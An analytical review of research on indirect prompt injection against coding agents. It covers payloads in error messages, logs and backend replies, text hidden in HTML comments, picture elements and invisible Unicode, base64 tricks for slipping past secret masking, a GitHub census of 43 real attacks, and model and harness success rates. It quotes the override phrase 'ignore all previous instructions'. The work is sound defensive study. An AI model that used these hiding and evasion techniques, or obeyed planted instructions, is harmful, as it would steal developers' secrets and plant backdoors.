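An instruction in an error message isn't suspicious in itself, because good error messages include what to do next. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) examined the next steps recommended in 3,001 good-faith error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. Harnesses also encourage agents to respond to errors. For example, the system prompt for mini-swe-agent, a small research agent, tells the model to analyze errors and try a different approach (reproduced in *INFUSE*, 2026).

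In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far an attacker can exploit this. The agent had to repair a failing test in a to-do-list application whose backend belonged to another team. The attacker controlled only the backend's replies. In one experiment, the researchers put the same text in a debugging document, in a log of the failure, or in the backend's reply to the agent's request. They told the agent to inspect the relevant material, so the payload reached the model every time.

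| Where the payload appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Backend's live reply | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each percentage is based on 45 runs, 15 for each of three harmful actions. For GPT-5.4-mini, the attack succeeded in 4 runs with the document and 42 with the live reply, so chance can't explain the gap.

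The wording may explain some of the difference, because Fu and colleagues generally wrote their payloads as advice for recovering from a failure, which fits better in the reply to a failed request than in a document. The backend could also repeat its reply whenever the agent retried, giving the payload more than one chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that live replies are a strong channel, but the document's low rate may be due more to this payload than to documents being a weak channel.

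#### Why the same advice worked in one study and failed in another

Fu and colleagues' main test covered ten harmful actions, four programming languages and five models in mini-swe-agent. The attack succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 runs (94.8%). On the Python version, it succeeded in 61.3% of runs in Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5.

One of the ten actions was installing a package that the attacker chose, which Codex with GPT-5.4-mini did in 93.3% of runs. In Bagmar and Saraf's test, the same model in Codex never installed the package that an error message recommended. They concluded that agents treat unsolicited install advice in program output as suspicious, but the later 93.3% result shows that this isn't generally true.

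The agents may have been able to check the advice in one study but not in the other. Bagmar and Saraf's package was missing from both the README and the dependency list, and the project already contained the module that the package was supposed to provide. Their transcripts show agents noticing these contradictions. In Fu and colleagues' test, the advice came from another team's service, so the agent may have had little to compare it with. In the 0DIN demonstration, the setup notes confirmed the error message. No study has varied only whether the agent can check the advice, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

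Bagmar and Saraf's result of zero also includes some runs in which the injection never reached the model. Codex often found the existing module first, so the error never appeared. They counted those runs as caught, although the model had no advice to reject.

In Fu and colleagues' product tests, Codex and Claude Code never followed the original payloads that asked them to change file permissions or add a login key. When the researchers described the same actions in less explicit terms, the attacks succeeded in 33% to 47% of runs. The products had evidently been reacting to the wording as well as the action.

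There is less evidence on test logs. *RepoGuardBench* included them among five carriers in 2,340 runs with small Qwen2.5-Coder models and found that code comments and rule files were the riskiest. That fits the middling result for logs in Fu and colleagues' experiment, but the Qwen models are too small and too old to show how a current agent would behave.

#### Who can write the output

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that a tampered test runner can inject text through its output. But anyone who can tamper with the runner can already run code on the developer's machine, as with a cloned repository. A remote backend, like a remote MCP server, sends only text, but the attacker still has to control a service that the developer's project depends on, which usually requires an insider or an earlier break-in.

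Strangers can plant text in logs more easily. *MetaPI* lists web and application error logs among the places where outsiders can do this. If a website logs part of each visitor's request, a stranger can add a sentence to the log by visiting the site. An agent may then read that sentence when someone asks it why the site is failing.

A harness can make the problem worse by giving error text more authority. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a design in which, after a tool call fails, the harness inserts details such as the error message into a recovery template and adds the result as a system message. If the harness copied an attacker's error text into the template unchanged, the text would move from a tool result to one of the most trusted roles. Whether this design can be exploited in practice is untested. In RoguePilot, GitHub's software similarly gave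 untrusted text more authority by turning an issue into the user's prompt.

#### What a live source can add

An attacker who controls a running service can keep influencing an agent after the first instruction. In one of Fu and colleagues' attacks, the backend returned instructions to expect failures and retry 100 times. Successful attacks used 12 million tokens on average, compared with about 6,000 for the normal task. The harness had no step limit, and adding one would have reduced token use.

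In another test, the agent also copied the payload into a new test interface. A fresh agent then ran that interface and made another copy for the next agent. The payload passed through five agents in a row with each of the three models tested. After the first step, the payload was in files that a reviewer could have found.

Fu and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the system prompt. After a general warning that tool output might be unsafe, the attack still succeeded in 94.7% of runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. A detailed list of forbidden actions cut these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%. But with that list, the models completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of harmless tasks that needed similar actions.

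### Package descriptions, commit messages and file names

There seem to be no published success rates for these channels. An agent may read a package's description when it looks the package up, and commit messages when it checks a project's history. It receives file names whenever it lists a directory.

MetaPI's guidance for planting test payloads counts commit messages, branch and tag names, and author fields as text that outsiders can write. It excludes file metadata, though it's unclear whether that includes file names. The guidance classifies possible channels but doesn't measure how well they work. Bagmar and Saraf didn't measure this either. They used misspelled packages to test whether an agent would install the wrong package, not whether it would follow an instruction in a package's name or description.

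The formula at least gives a rough idea of where to look first. A file name has little room for an instruction, but it reaches the model even if the agent never opens the file. Guo and colleagues' coding tasks required a file listing, so a payload in a file name would have reached the model in nearly every run. A payload in a package description would have reached it only if the agent had looked up that package.

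## Hidden and encoded text

In most of the channels described so far, an attacker can plant a payload in plain view. But a maintainer who sees an issue telling an agent to print its access token will probably delete it, and a filter that looks for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" may remove the payload before it reaches the model. Attackers hide text to get it past people, and encode or alter it to get it past filters. A model can read hidden text if it is in plain English, but has to decode encoded text before it can follow the instructions.

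### What the model receives

GitHub stores issues, comments and READMEs as Markdown and renders them as web pages for people. Most agents receive the Markdown itself, according to Nakibly and his co-author Babo, so an agent can receive text that the maintainer never sees. The table assumes that nothing filters the text before it reaches the model.

| Method | What a person sees | What the model receives |
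|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Nothing | Ordinary text between comment markers |
| CSS (a web page's styling rules) | Nothing, where the page applies the styling | Ordinary text plus styling |
| White LaTeX (a formula in the background color) | An apparently blank area | Ordinary text plus formatting commands |
| Invisible Unicode characters | Nothing | Characters that stand for letters, which it must decode |
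| Base64 or hex (data written as letters and digits) | A meaningless string | The same string, which it must decode |
| Altered characters | Odd-looking text | The same text, which it may or may not be able to read |

Invisible Unicode both hides the text and encodes it. It gets past a human reader, but the model doesn't receive plain English.

Some of these methods work only in certain places. GitHub removes inline CSS, so text hidden that way shows up on github.com but can be invisible when a package registry, documentation site or editor preview displays the same README. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues loaded pages from the open web in a browser and checked whether a person could see the planted text. The hidden text was tiny, transparent, the same color as the background, or outside the visible area.

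Unicode characters can also be invisible in one program and visible in another. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) displayed 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data table. Of these, 130 had no visible effect, but according to the study, some of them may show up in other browsers or editors.

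Hiding a plain-English payload doesn't seem to make a model more likely to follow it. In IssueTrojanBench, hidden and visible payloads succeeded equally often. *When Skills Lie* (2026) found that a hidden comment at the end of an otherwise legitimate skill influenced DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air. The models' output included plans to use sensitive tools, but the paper didn't show that they caused any damage. Hiding the payload helps the attacker earlier, when a person decides whether to install the skill, merge the change or assign the issue to an agent. In the three-factor formula, it raises the chance of delivery and leaves the chance of compliance roughly unchanged.

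### The GitHub census

Nakibly and Babo measured how often people on GitHub hide text meant for AI agents. They collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95.1 million. They added about 47.6 million items, including comments and reviews, from GH Archive, an incomplete public record of GitHub activity. They also scanned the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories.

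After the researchers removed routine markers left by software, 4.9 million of the roughly 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments still contained hidden text. The researchers then used two language models to narrow these down to 13,141. In 7,890 of those, all the hidden text came from a template that GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request, so the person who posted the item hadn't written it. The researchers reviewed the other 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281, about 16 per million items.

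| Purpose of the hidden text | Issues, pull requests and comments | Repositories with such text in the README | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 0 | An agent claims an issue so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 80 | A request for Copilot to write its review in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 23 | A note telling agents not to edit a section reserved for people |
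| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 4 | A fake note telling a triage agent to approve the issue |
| Total | 2,281 | 107 | |

The second language model had labeled 1,019 of the manually reviewed items as attacks, but only 32 of them were. It had labeled another 11 genuine attacks as attempts to steer what an agent writes, which brought the total to 43. A count based on the model's labels alone would have overstated the number of attacks more than twentyfold. The true number could be higher than 43, because the manual review couldn't recover anything the models had already discarded.

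#### The 43 attacks

Attackers put 39 of the 43 payloads in issue bodies, usually after a believable bug report or request, and the other four in pull requests. The census found no attacks in comments, but this is weak evidence that attackers avoid them, because the comments came only from GH Archive. By August 2026, GH Archive held about 2% as many issues as the researchers collected directly.

In 24 cases, the payload targeted a specific agent that the project ran, most often one that sorts new issues. The attackers tried to steal secrets such as access tokens in 19 payloads, to use the agent for a side job in 16, and to forge its verdict in eight. Nine payloads named the target agent's real tools or output fields. Those names appear only in the project's public workflow files, so the attackers had evidently read those files.

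The 43 attacks came from fewer than 43 attackers. One account posted the same issue in 11 of its own repositories, instructing any agent that worked on it to follow the account and star its projects. Six payloads sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that a payload ran. Nakibly and Babo still counted these as attacks because such services can receive real secrets.

Attacks are rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, but most stay available for a long time. When the researchers checked again in November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with the hidden text intact. Some were in issues that maintainers had closed, because closing an issue doesn't remove its text.

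#### How the authors hid the text

The detector for issues, pull requests and comments searched only for HTML comments, so all 2,281 of its findings were in them. The README detector searched for four methods. Of its 107 findings, 105 used HTML comments, one used CSS, one used invisible Unicode, and none used white LaTeX. Nakibly and Babo conclude that they missed little by searching issues only for HTML comments. They point out that HTML comments need no special characters and are already common for legitimate purposes.

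The README result gives that conclusion only limited support. Maintainers write READMEs, and most of the hidden text there was meant to steer a visitor's agent, so they had little reason to worry about filters. An attacker who knows that a platform removes HTML comments has a reason to find another way to hide text. Only four of the README findings were attacks, and these were two payloads that each appeared in both a repository and a renamed copy of it.

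Other evidence confirms that attackers use HTML comments. Microsoft (2026) reported finding payloads in public repositories whose workflows used AI products from several companies. One payload was in an HTML comment in an issue.

Prompt injections hidden in invisible Unicode are often demonstrated but seldom found in practice. Nakibly and Babo found invisible characters in 1,777 READMEs and decoded every passage by hand. Almost all were legitimate, such as characters that select the form of an emoji or control how Persian letters join. Some repositories for security testing contained encoded jailbreaks, but only one README had an instruction for the agent reading it, which was to praise a named contributor's work.

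### Whether the attacks work

To test whether the attacks could succeed, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 offline on five models. Each model received the item's title and Markdown, with a short system prompt for the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. It could request shell commands, read files, add labels and post comments through mock tools that did nothing. Each model processed every item once as written and once without its HTML comments, for a total of 430 runs. The table shows the results for the items as written.

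| Model | Followed all or part of the payload | Returned no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed four of the eight payloads that tried to forge a verdict, four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets, and none of the 16 that proposed a side job. Forgery may have had the highest success rate because changing a label is close to a triage agent's normal work, but eight successes are too few to be sure.

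A team that wants an agent to read every new issue has good reason to choose a small, fast model, so the result for Luna may be more relevant to issue triage than the four zeros. Opus returned no answer for about half of the items, which stopped the attack but also left those issues unprocessed. It still returned nothing for six items after the researchers removed the hidden text, so the visible text alone must have triggered some of its refusals.

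The zeros don't prove that the other models are immune. If a model followed 5% of such payloads and the runs were independent, it would still have an 11% chance of following none of them:

0.95⁴³ = 0.11

Each model produced only one response per item, so the researchers could judge multi-step attacks only by their first step. They used simplified versions of real projects' system prompts and had to reconstruct nine items that had been deleted or edited. The replay shows that some payloads found on GitHub work against a current model, but not how often they worked on GitHub.

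No model followed a payload after the HTML comments were removed. This result was almost guaranteed, because the comments contained every payload and an action counted as compliance only if the same model hadn't taken it on the stripped version. The comparison confirms that the hidden text caused Luna's eight harmful responses, but it can't show how well a filter would work against an attacker who hid the text in another way.

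### Why the filter's coverage matters

GitHub filters hidden characters from users' text before passing it to Copilot cloud agent, which can work on issues maintainers assign to it. GitHub's documentation gives HTML comments as an example of what the filter removes.

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits got around this protection on a small web application it had built for the purpose. *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* describes an outsider who files an issue that politely requests Spanish and French translations and contains a hidden payload. A maintainer sees an ordinary feature request and assigns it to Copilot.

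Trail of Bits considered several places to hide text in an issue. The platform removed HTML comments before Copilot received the issue. Text in an image's written description would have left a suspicious blank space on the page. Text inside an HTML picture element, which web pages use to offer several versions of an image, was invisible on the page but still reached Copilot because the platform removed only the outer tags.

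Copilot then produced a pull request that added the translations and put a backdoor in a lock file, a long, machine-generated list of exact package versions that programmers rarely review line by line. Trail of Bits reports no success rate. The payload's hiding place was only one reason the attack worked, since Trail of Bits also wrote the payload to look like an earlier conversation with the user. But the same payload would have failed in an HTML comment, because it would not have reached the model.

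A test that uses only one hiding method can therefore be misleading about an agent's safety. If the platform removes text hidden that way, the attack success rate will be zero even if the model would have obeyed the text. Nakibly and Babo's README detector had a related gap, since it checked for four hiding methods and a picture element wasn't one of them.

#### Different products, different filters

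A company's products may not all filter text the same way. In the CamoLeak attack, a researcher hid a payload in an invisible comment in a pull request's description, and Copilot Chat received it, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak*. GitHub has since fixed the vulnerability. RoguePilot also relied on an HTML comment, which reached Copilot through Codespaces.

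The evidence conflicts on whether HTML comments reach Copilot's issue-solving agent. GitHub's documentation and the Trail of Bits demonstration both indicate that they don't, but Techzine reported in 2026 that a researcher named Guan had attacked the agent with a payload in an HTML comment in an issue. The filter that removes comments might have failed or changed between versions. It might also have applied only to the first prompt, and the agent might then have fetched the issue again with a tool that returned the original Markdown. The published accounts don't show which of these happened, if any.

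### What stripping costs

Removing every HTML comment would have blocked all 43 attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census. It would also have removed the other 2,238 findings (98% of the total), including markers that stop two agents from working on the same issue and notes that reserve part of a pull request for a person. Blanket removal is becoming more disruptive, because the rate at which projects used hidden text to coordinate their own agents rose fivefold between June and September 2026.

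Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering hidden text by author instead. The platform would remove what outsiders wrote and keep what the project's members and bots wrote. This would probably have stopped most of the attacks on established projects, since nearly all came from accounts unconnected to the project.

One case in the census shows how an outsider could get past such a filter. The owner of a small Discord game has a bot that turns players' requests into GitHub issues, which a coding agent then implements. One player's request included a hidden instruction to award that player a million points whenever someone used a new command, and to keep this secret during review. Because the bot created the issue, a filter that trusts the project's own bots would leave the hidden instruction in.

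Agents that rely on hidden markers also need to check who posted them. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check, and anyone who can comment can type the same text. They didn't examine whether the projects' software verifies who posted a marker, and they found no attack that copied a real one.

GitHub already filters comments by author for Copilot cloud agent, which never receives comments from people without write access to the repository. The filter doesn't protect against a stranger's issue once a maintainer has assigned it to the agent, as in the Trail of Bits demonstration.

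### Instructions that need decoding

With encoded text, compliance has two parts:

P(complies, given delivery) = P(decodes, given delivery) × P(follows, given decoding)

A model can read essentially any payload written in plain English. Encoding makes the payload harder for the model to read, so an attacker gains only if it also makes the payload much more likely to get past a filter. Suppose a filter lets through 5% of plain payloads and 90% of encoded ones, and the model decodes 10% of the encoded payloads it receives and follows half of all the instructions it can read. Then 2.5% of plain payloads succeed, compared with 4.5% of encoded ones.

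Plain: 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5%

Encoded: 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 4.5%

Encoding helps the attacker here, but without the filter the plain payload would succeed 50% of the time and the encoded one only 5%.

Experiments suggest that altering a payload usually weakens it. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) tested several versions of one injection. The original wording succeeded in more than 12% of attempts, as did a version that only added terminal formatting codes in front. More heavily altered versions succeeded less often, and none of the models appeared able to decode a binary version without help. Newer models may be better at decoding.

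*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that collected about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Attempts that hid or encoded text succeeded 3.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts and 4.3% for the best strategy, which imitated the model's own reasoning. Most attempts combined several strategies, so these rates don't isolate the effect of encoding. The competition required the agent's final answer to conceal the attack, but it didn't require attackers to get the payload past a human reader, which is the main reason to hide text in a repository.

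In one project in the census, an attacker filed the same request in two issues, the second with altered characters. In the replay, Luna ran the commands in the first issue but didn't follow the second. Luna responded only once to each, so the difference could easily be chance.

#### A controlled test of invisible Unicode

The most direct evidence comes from *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026), which tested whether five models would decode and follow invisible instructions. Each model received a trivia question with a hidden instruction to give a specific wrong answer, so Graves could tell from the response whether the model had followed the hidden instruction.

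He used two encodings. One replaces each letter with a single character from a little-used set called Unicode Tags. The other writes each letter as eight binary digits, using two kinds of zero-width character as 0 and 1, so a 12-character instruction becomes 96 invisible characters. Some models could also run Python code. The system prompt gave no hint, named the characters involved, or explained the encoding in full. Across all encodings and hints, the share of answers that followed the hidden instruction was:

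| Model | Without the Python tool | With the Python tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made a large difference because a model that can write a short program doesn't have to decode the characters itself. Coding agents can nearly always run programs, so the right-hand column looks like the relevant one.

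The averages in that column greatly overstate the risk from a planted file, because three of the four test conditions included a hint. With no hint and no tool, at most 1.1% of answers followed the hidden instruction. With the tool but no hint, the rate was between 0% and 11%, depending on the model and encoding. The models could often decode the text but rarely did so without a hint.

An attacker who controls only a README or an issue can't add a decoding hint to the system prompt. They could explain the encoding in the visible text, but a maintainer would then see the explanation. They might be able to put the explanation in a channel that few people read, such as an MCP tool description, but someone who can write there could write the instruction in plain English instead.

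Graves also placed the invisible characters inside the user's own question. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the same instruction would work less well in a project file. The hidden instruction was only to give a wrong trivia answer, so a model that followed it might still have refused to steal a password. Graves did not test a complete coding agent, and the models are no longer the newest.

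The most effective encoding depended on the company that made the model. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions but almost none of those in Unicode Tags. Claude Opus 4 followed all the Tags instructions and 48% to 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suggests that the companies' software may split these characters into tokens differently, but he didn't test this. An attacker could include both encodings, so the difference offers little protection.

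Graves's comparison of wording is less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 followed 59.6% of instructions that began with an order to ignore everything before them, compared with 43.7% of neutral ones, and he suggests that the forceful phrasing may have helped. But every forceful instruction came with a full explanation of the encoding, while the neutral average appears to include runs without any hint. Without those runs, the neutral rate would be at least about 62%, so the forceful wording probably didn't help.

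A filter could remove invisible characters before the model receives them, but removing all of them would damage emoji and text in several languages, as the legitimate uses in the GitHub census suggest. Graves recommends targeting the patterns that encoded messages use, such as long runs of zero-width characters.

### When the model doesn't have to decode anything

Encoding hinders an attack much less if another program does the decoding. In an attack described in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a web page gives the agent a plain-English reason to run a command that is partly encoded in base64. The shell decodes that part during execution. The model only has to follow the readable instruction, and a filter that searches for suspicious commands finds a meaningless string.

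The paper claims a success rate of 100% against unprotected agents. Those agents were investigating security weaknesses, and the page presented the command as part of that work, so the rate may not apply to an agent fixing a bug. The attack is still relevant to coding agents because they can also run shell commands. A permission prompt could show the developer the whole command, but few people could tell what the encoded part does. A harness could decode it first or refuse to run commands with encoded sections, though some legitimate commands contain them too.

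Attackers also encode what the agent sends out. In July 2026, someone posted an issue in the repository for Google's Gemini CLI that looked like an ordinary bug report. Nakibly and Babo found that it contained hidden instructions for the project's triage agent to convert an access token to base64 and store it under a harmless-looking name. GitHub automatically masks secrets in its logs, but it doesn't recognize the token in base64.

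Microsoft used a similar trick in a laboratory test of Claude Code's GitHub Action. The agent's shell ran in a sandbox without access to secrets, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, so the agent could read its own API key. The payload described the task as a compliance review and instructed the model to alter the key slightly before reporting it. The model didn't refuse, and GitHub's scanner missed the altered key because it looks for known key formats. Anthropic fixed the flaw in May 2026 by blocking the tool from reading the system files that exposed the key, which works regardless of how an attacker asks the model to alter it.

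## Differences between models and agent programs

In the coding tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 followed the same payload about four times as often in a README as in a code file. Changing the model made a much bigger difference. Given the same payload, three models almost never followed it, and another followed it two-thirds of the time.

### One payload, eight models

The table gives each model's conditional attack success rate in percent. The workflow tasks involved GitHub, Slack and two other team tools. The tool-use tasks were the office, banking and travel tasks described earlier.

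| Model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 65.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 21.5 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 43.6 |

A newer model can be much safer than its predecessor. GPT-5.6 followed the payload one-twentieth as often as GPT-5.4 in the coding tests. But age doesn't explain all the differences in the table, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had different results despite coming out within about a month of each other in early 2026.

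Gemini must also have obeyed some instructions that GPT-5.4 almost never followed when they were in a project file. The coding tests had seven goals. If each goal had about the same number of runs, a model that always followed the four less destructive goals and never the other three would score only 57%. Gemini scored 67%, so it must sometimes have deleted the account file, redefined a command so that it deletes files, or followed the attacker's web page.

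Results on one kind of task don't carry over to another. GPT-5-mini followed none of the payloads in the office, banking and travel tasks, but about a fifth of those in the coding and workflow tests.

In the coding and workflow tests, the Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and the others ran in OpenAI's equivalent, so part of the Claude models' advantage could come from the harness. Their harness didn't block every attack, since both Claude models followed a few payloads in the workflow tests. In the tool-use tests, all eight models ran in the same harness and the Claude models still scored zero, but so did GPT-5-mini.

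The payload may also have favored some models. The fixed template that Guo and colleagues printed is a personal message to "GPT-4", signed by a named user. Other models could treat the wrong name as a sign of forgery, and GPT-4o, the closest relative of GPT-4 in the test, had the highest tool-use rate. Gemini's results show that the wrong name doesn't stop every model from complying. Repeating the test with each model's own name would show how much the name matters.

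For this one payload, the zeros in the coding column are probably close to the truth. The README and TODO list alone account for 420 runs if each combination of task, position and goal ran once. A model that received 400 payloads and had a true success rate of 1% would have only about a 2% chance of following none of them:

0.99⁴⁰⁰ = 0.018

A different payload could do much better. Guo and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.4 even though they had trained it only against GPT-4o. They didn't report trying it on GPT-5.6 or the Claude models.

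### Which files each model opens

For GPT-5.4, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5-mini, payloads in the README and TODO list worked better than those in code and data files. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't fit this pattern, mainly because it opened the README and TODO list in under 5% of its runs, while it opened code and data files in 77% to 88%.

Guo and colleagues report a high rate for Gemini on documentation. But if each combination of task, position and goal ran once, Gemini opened the README in at most ten of 210 runs, and one or two readings per goal are too few to rank documentation against other channels.

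Nearly all the payloads that reached Gemini were in code and data files, so its overall rate of 67% is a reasonable estimate of how often it obeyed them there. Multiplying by the reading rates gives the share of all runs in which such an attack would succeed:

0.77 × 0.67 = 52%

0.88 × 0.67 = 59%

An attacker who knew that a project's developers used Gemini would therefore do at least ten times better by putting the injection in a code or data file than in the README. The same attacker would do better with the README against GPT-5.4, assuming that GPT-5.4 opens all of these files about equally often.

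Gemini skipped the documentation even though the user's request told the agent to skim it. This protected Gemini from injections in that channel but made it no more resistant to injections in what it did read. It also suggests a weakness in how researchers choose where to plant payloads, because the files that one model reliably opens may not include the ones another model tends to open.

The models also had different weak points on tool-use tasks outside coding. GPT-4o was most vulnerable to injections in web pages, reviews and local files, whereas Gemini was more vulnerable to those in cloud documents and calendar entries. A team that filters only the sources its current model handles badly may have to redo its filtering when it changes models.

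### Whether a failed attack produces a warning

Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 ignored 66.8% of the payloads that failed in the tool-use tests and refused or flagged the other 33.2%, while GPT-4o refused or flagged only 0.7%.

These percentages leave out successful attacks, which GPT-4o let through far more often. If the breakdown covers the same runs as the table above, GPT-5.4 flagged about 33% of all the payloads it read and GPT-4o only 0.4%:

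GPT-5.4: 0.997 × 0.332 = 33%

GPT-4o: 0.564 × 0.007 = 0.4%

The newer model was much more likely to warn the user, but it still gave no warning about two-thirds of the payloads. A model that resists injections also does not necessarily report them. In the replay of attacks found on GitHub, neither Claude Sonnet 5.5 nor Opus 5.5 followed any injections, but Sonnet pointed out more than half of them and Opus pointed out none.

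When several agents work on the same repository, a payload that one model ignores can still affect another. If a strong model doesn't mention the payload, nobody removes it, and a weaker model may later read and follow it.

### What developers report about their own models

Model developers often test with an adaptive attacker, who changes the payload after each failure. They publish the results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. The results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and on what the model is doing.

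VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A developer whose coding agent also controls a browser can't rely on the coding result.

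In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Digital Applied (2026), an adaptive attacker who made 200 attempts per coding scenario had a success rate of 0.41% against them and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. These are probably rates per attempt, since a rate of 0.41% per scenario would require more than 240 scenarios. If so, the chance that at least one of the 200 attempts works is higher, possibly much higher.

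Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but has a worse prompt injection result in coding. The model may have become more vulnerable, or Anthropic may have improved its attack between the two system cards. Without a test of both models under the same attack, the two results don't establish a trend.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a comparison from the July system card for Claude Opus 5. The comparison uses a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that isn't limited to coding.

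| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |

In the fixed-payload tests, attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded 0.6% of the time on coding and never on tool use. Here, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol a fifth of the time. The two tests use different tasks and goals, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from better attacks, but it is a good reason not to treat 0.6% as an upper limit. The name "GPT-5.6" also covers several models. Anthropic found the other variants less robust than Sol, which fits the GitHub replay, where the small variant Luna was the only model to follow any payloads.

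Anthropic sells Claude and chose which results to publish, which is a reason for some caution about the comparison with its competitors. But the benchmark comes from another company, and Guo and colleagues also found the Claude models to be among the most resistant in their tests.

#### Why more attempts help less than expected

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a small chance of success would only have to keep trying. The results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, show how far this is from the truth. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Independent attempts would have produced:

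10 attempts: 1 − 0.953¹⁰ = 38%

100 attempts: 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ = 99%

Opus 5 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 3.0% of the time, but the measured figure is 2.0%. Some situations are evidently much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who keeps failing against one project may gain more by moving to another than by rewriting the payload again.

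#### Claude Opus 5.5

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported prompt injection test. But in Anthropic's tests of agents, which left out the additional safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

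A model can stop an injected instruction by recognizing that it didn't come from the user, or by refusing because the action is harmful whoever asked for it. Opus 5.5 seems to be good at the first and weaker at the second. It might therefore be less likely than an earlier Claude model to stop a payload that passes for the user's own request, though this is an inference from the two results and Anthropic didn't measure it.

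Opus 5.5 is no longer Anthropic's latest release. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), those two models came out on November 9.

### The same model in different harnesses

Zhu and colleagues ran their poisoned repositories in three harnesses. They planted code rather than written instructions, so the results show how often an agent executed something harmful. The table covers runs without added skills or rules.

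| Harness and model | Attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert | Attack succeeded when the user asked for tests | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 10.5% | 44.7% | 36.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 12.8% | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 6.0% | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% | 8.5% | 12.2% | 0.0% |

Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in Codex barely changed the attack success rate, but moving GPT-5.4 from Codex to OpenCode cut it by two-thirds. Comparing only Codex with Claude Code would not have separated the effect of the model from that of the agent program, and many readers would have attributed the difference to the model.

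OpenCode doesn't seem to have made GPT-5.4 more alert, because the agent raised fewer warnings there. It may simply have done less work and so run the malicious code less often. But if successful attacks had fallen only in proportion to completed tasks, the rate in OpenCode would have been 12.7%, not 7.7%:

22.6% × 20.6 / 36.8 = 12.7%

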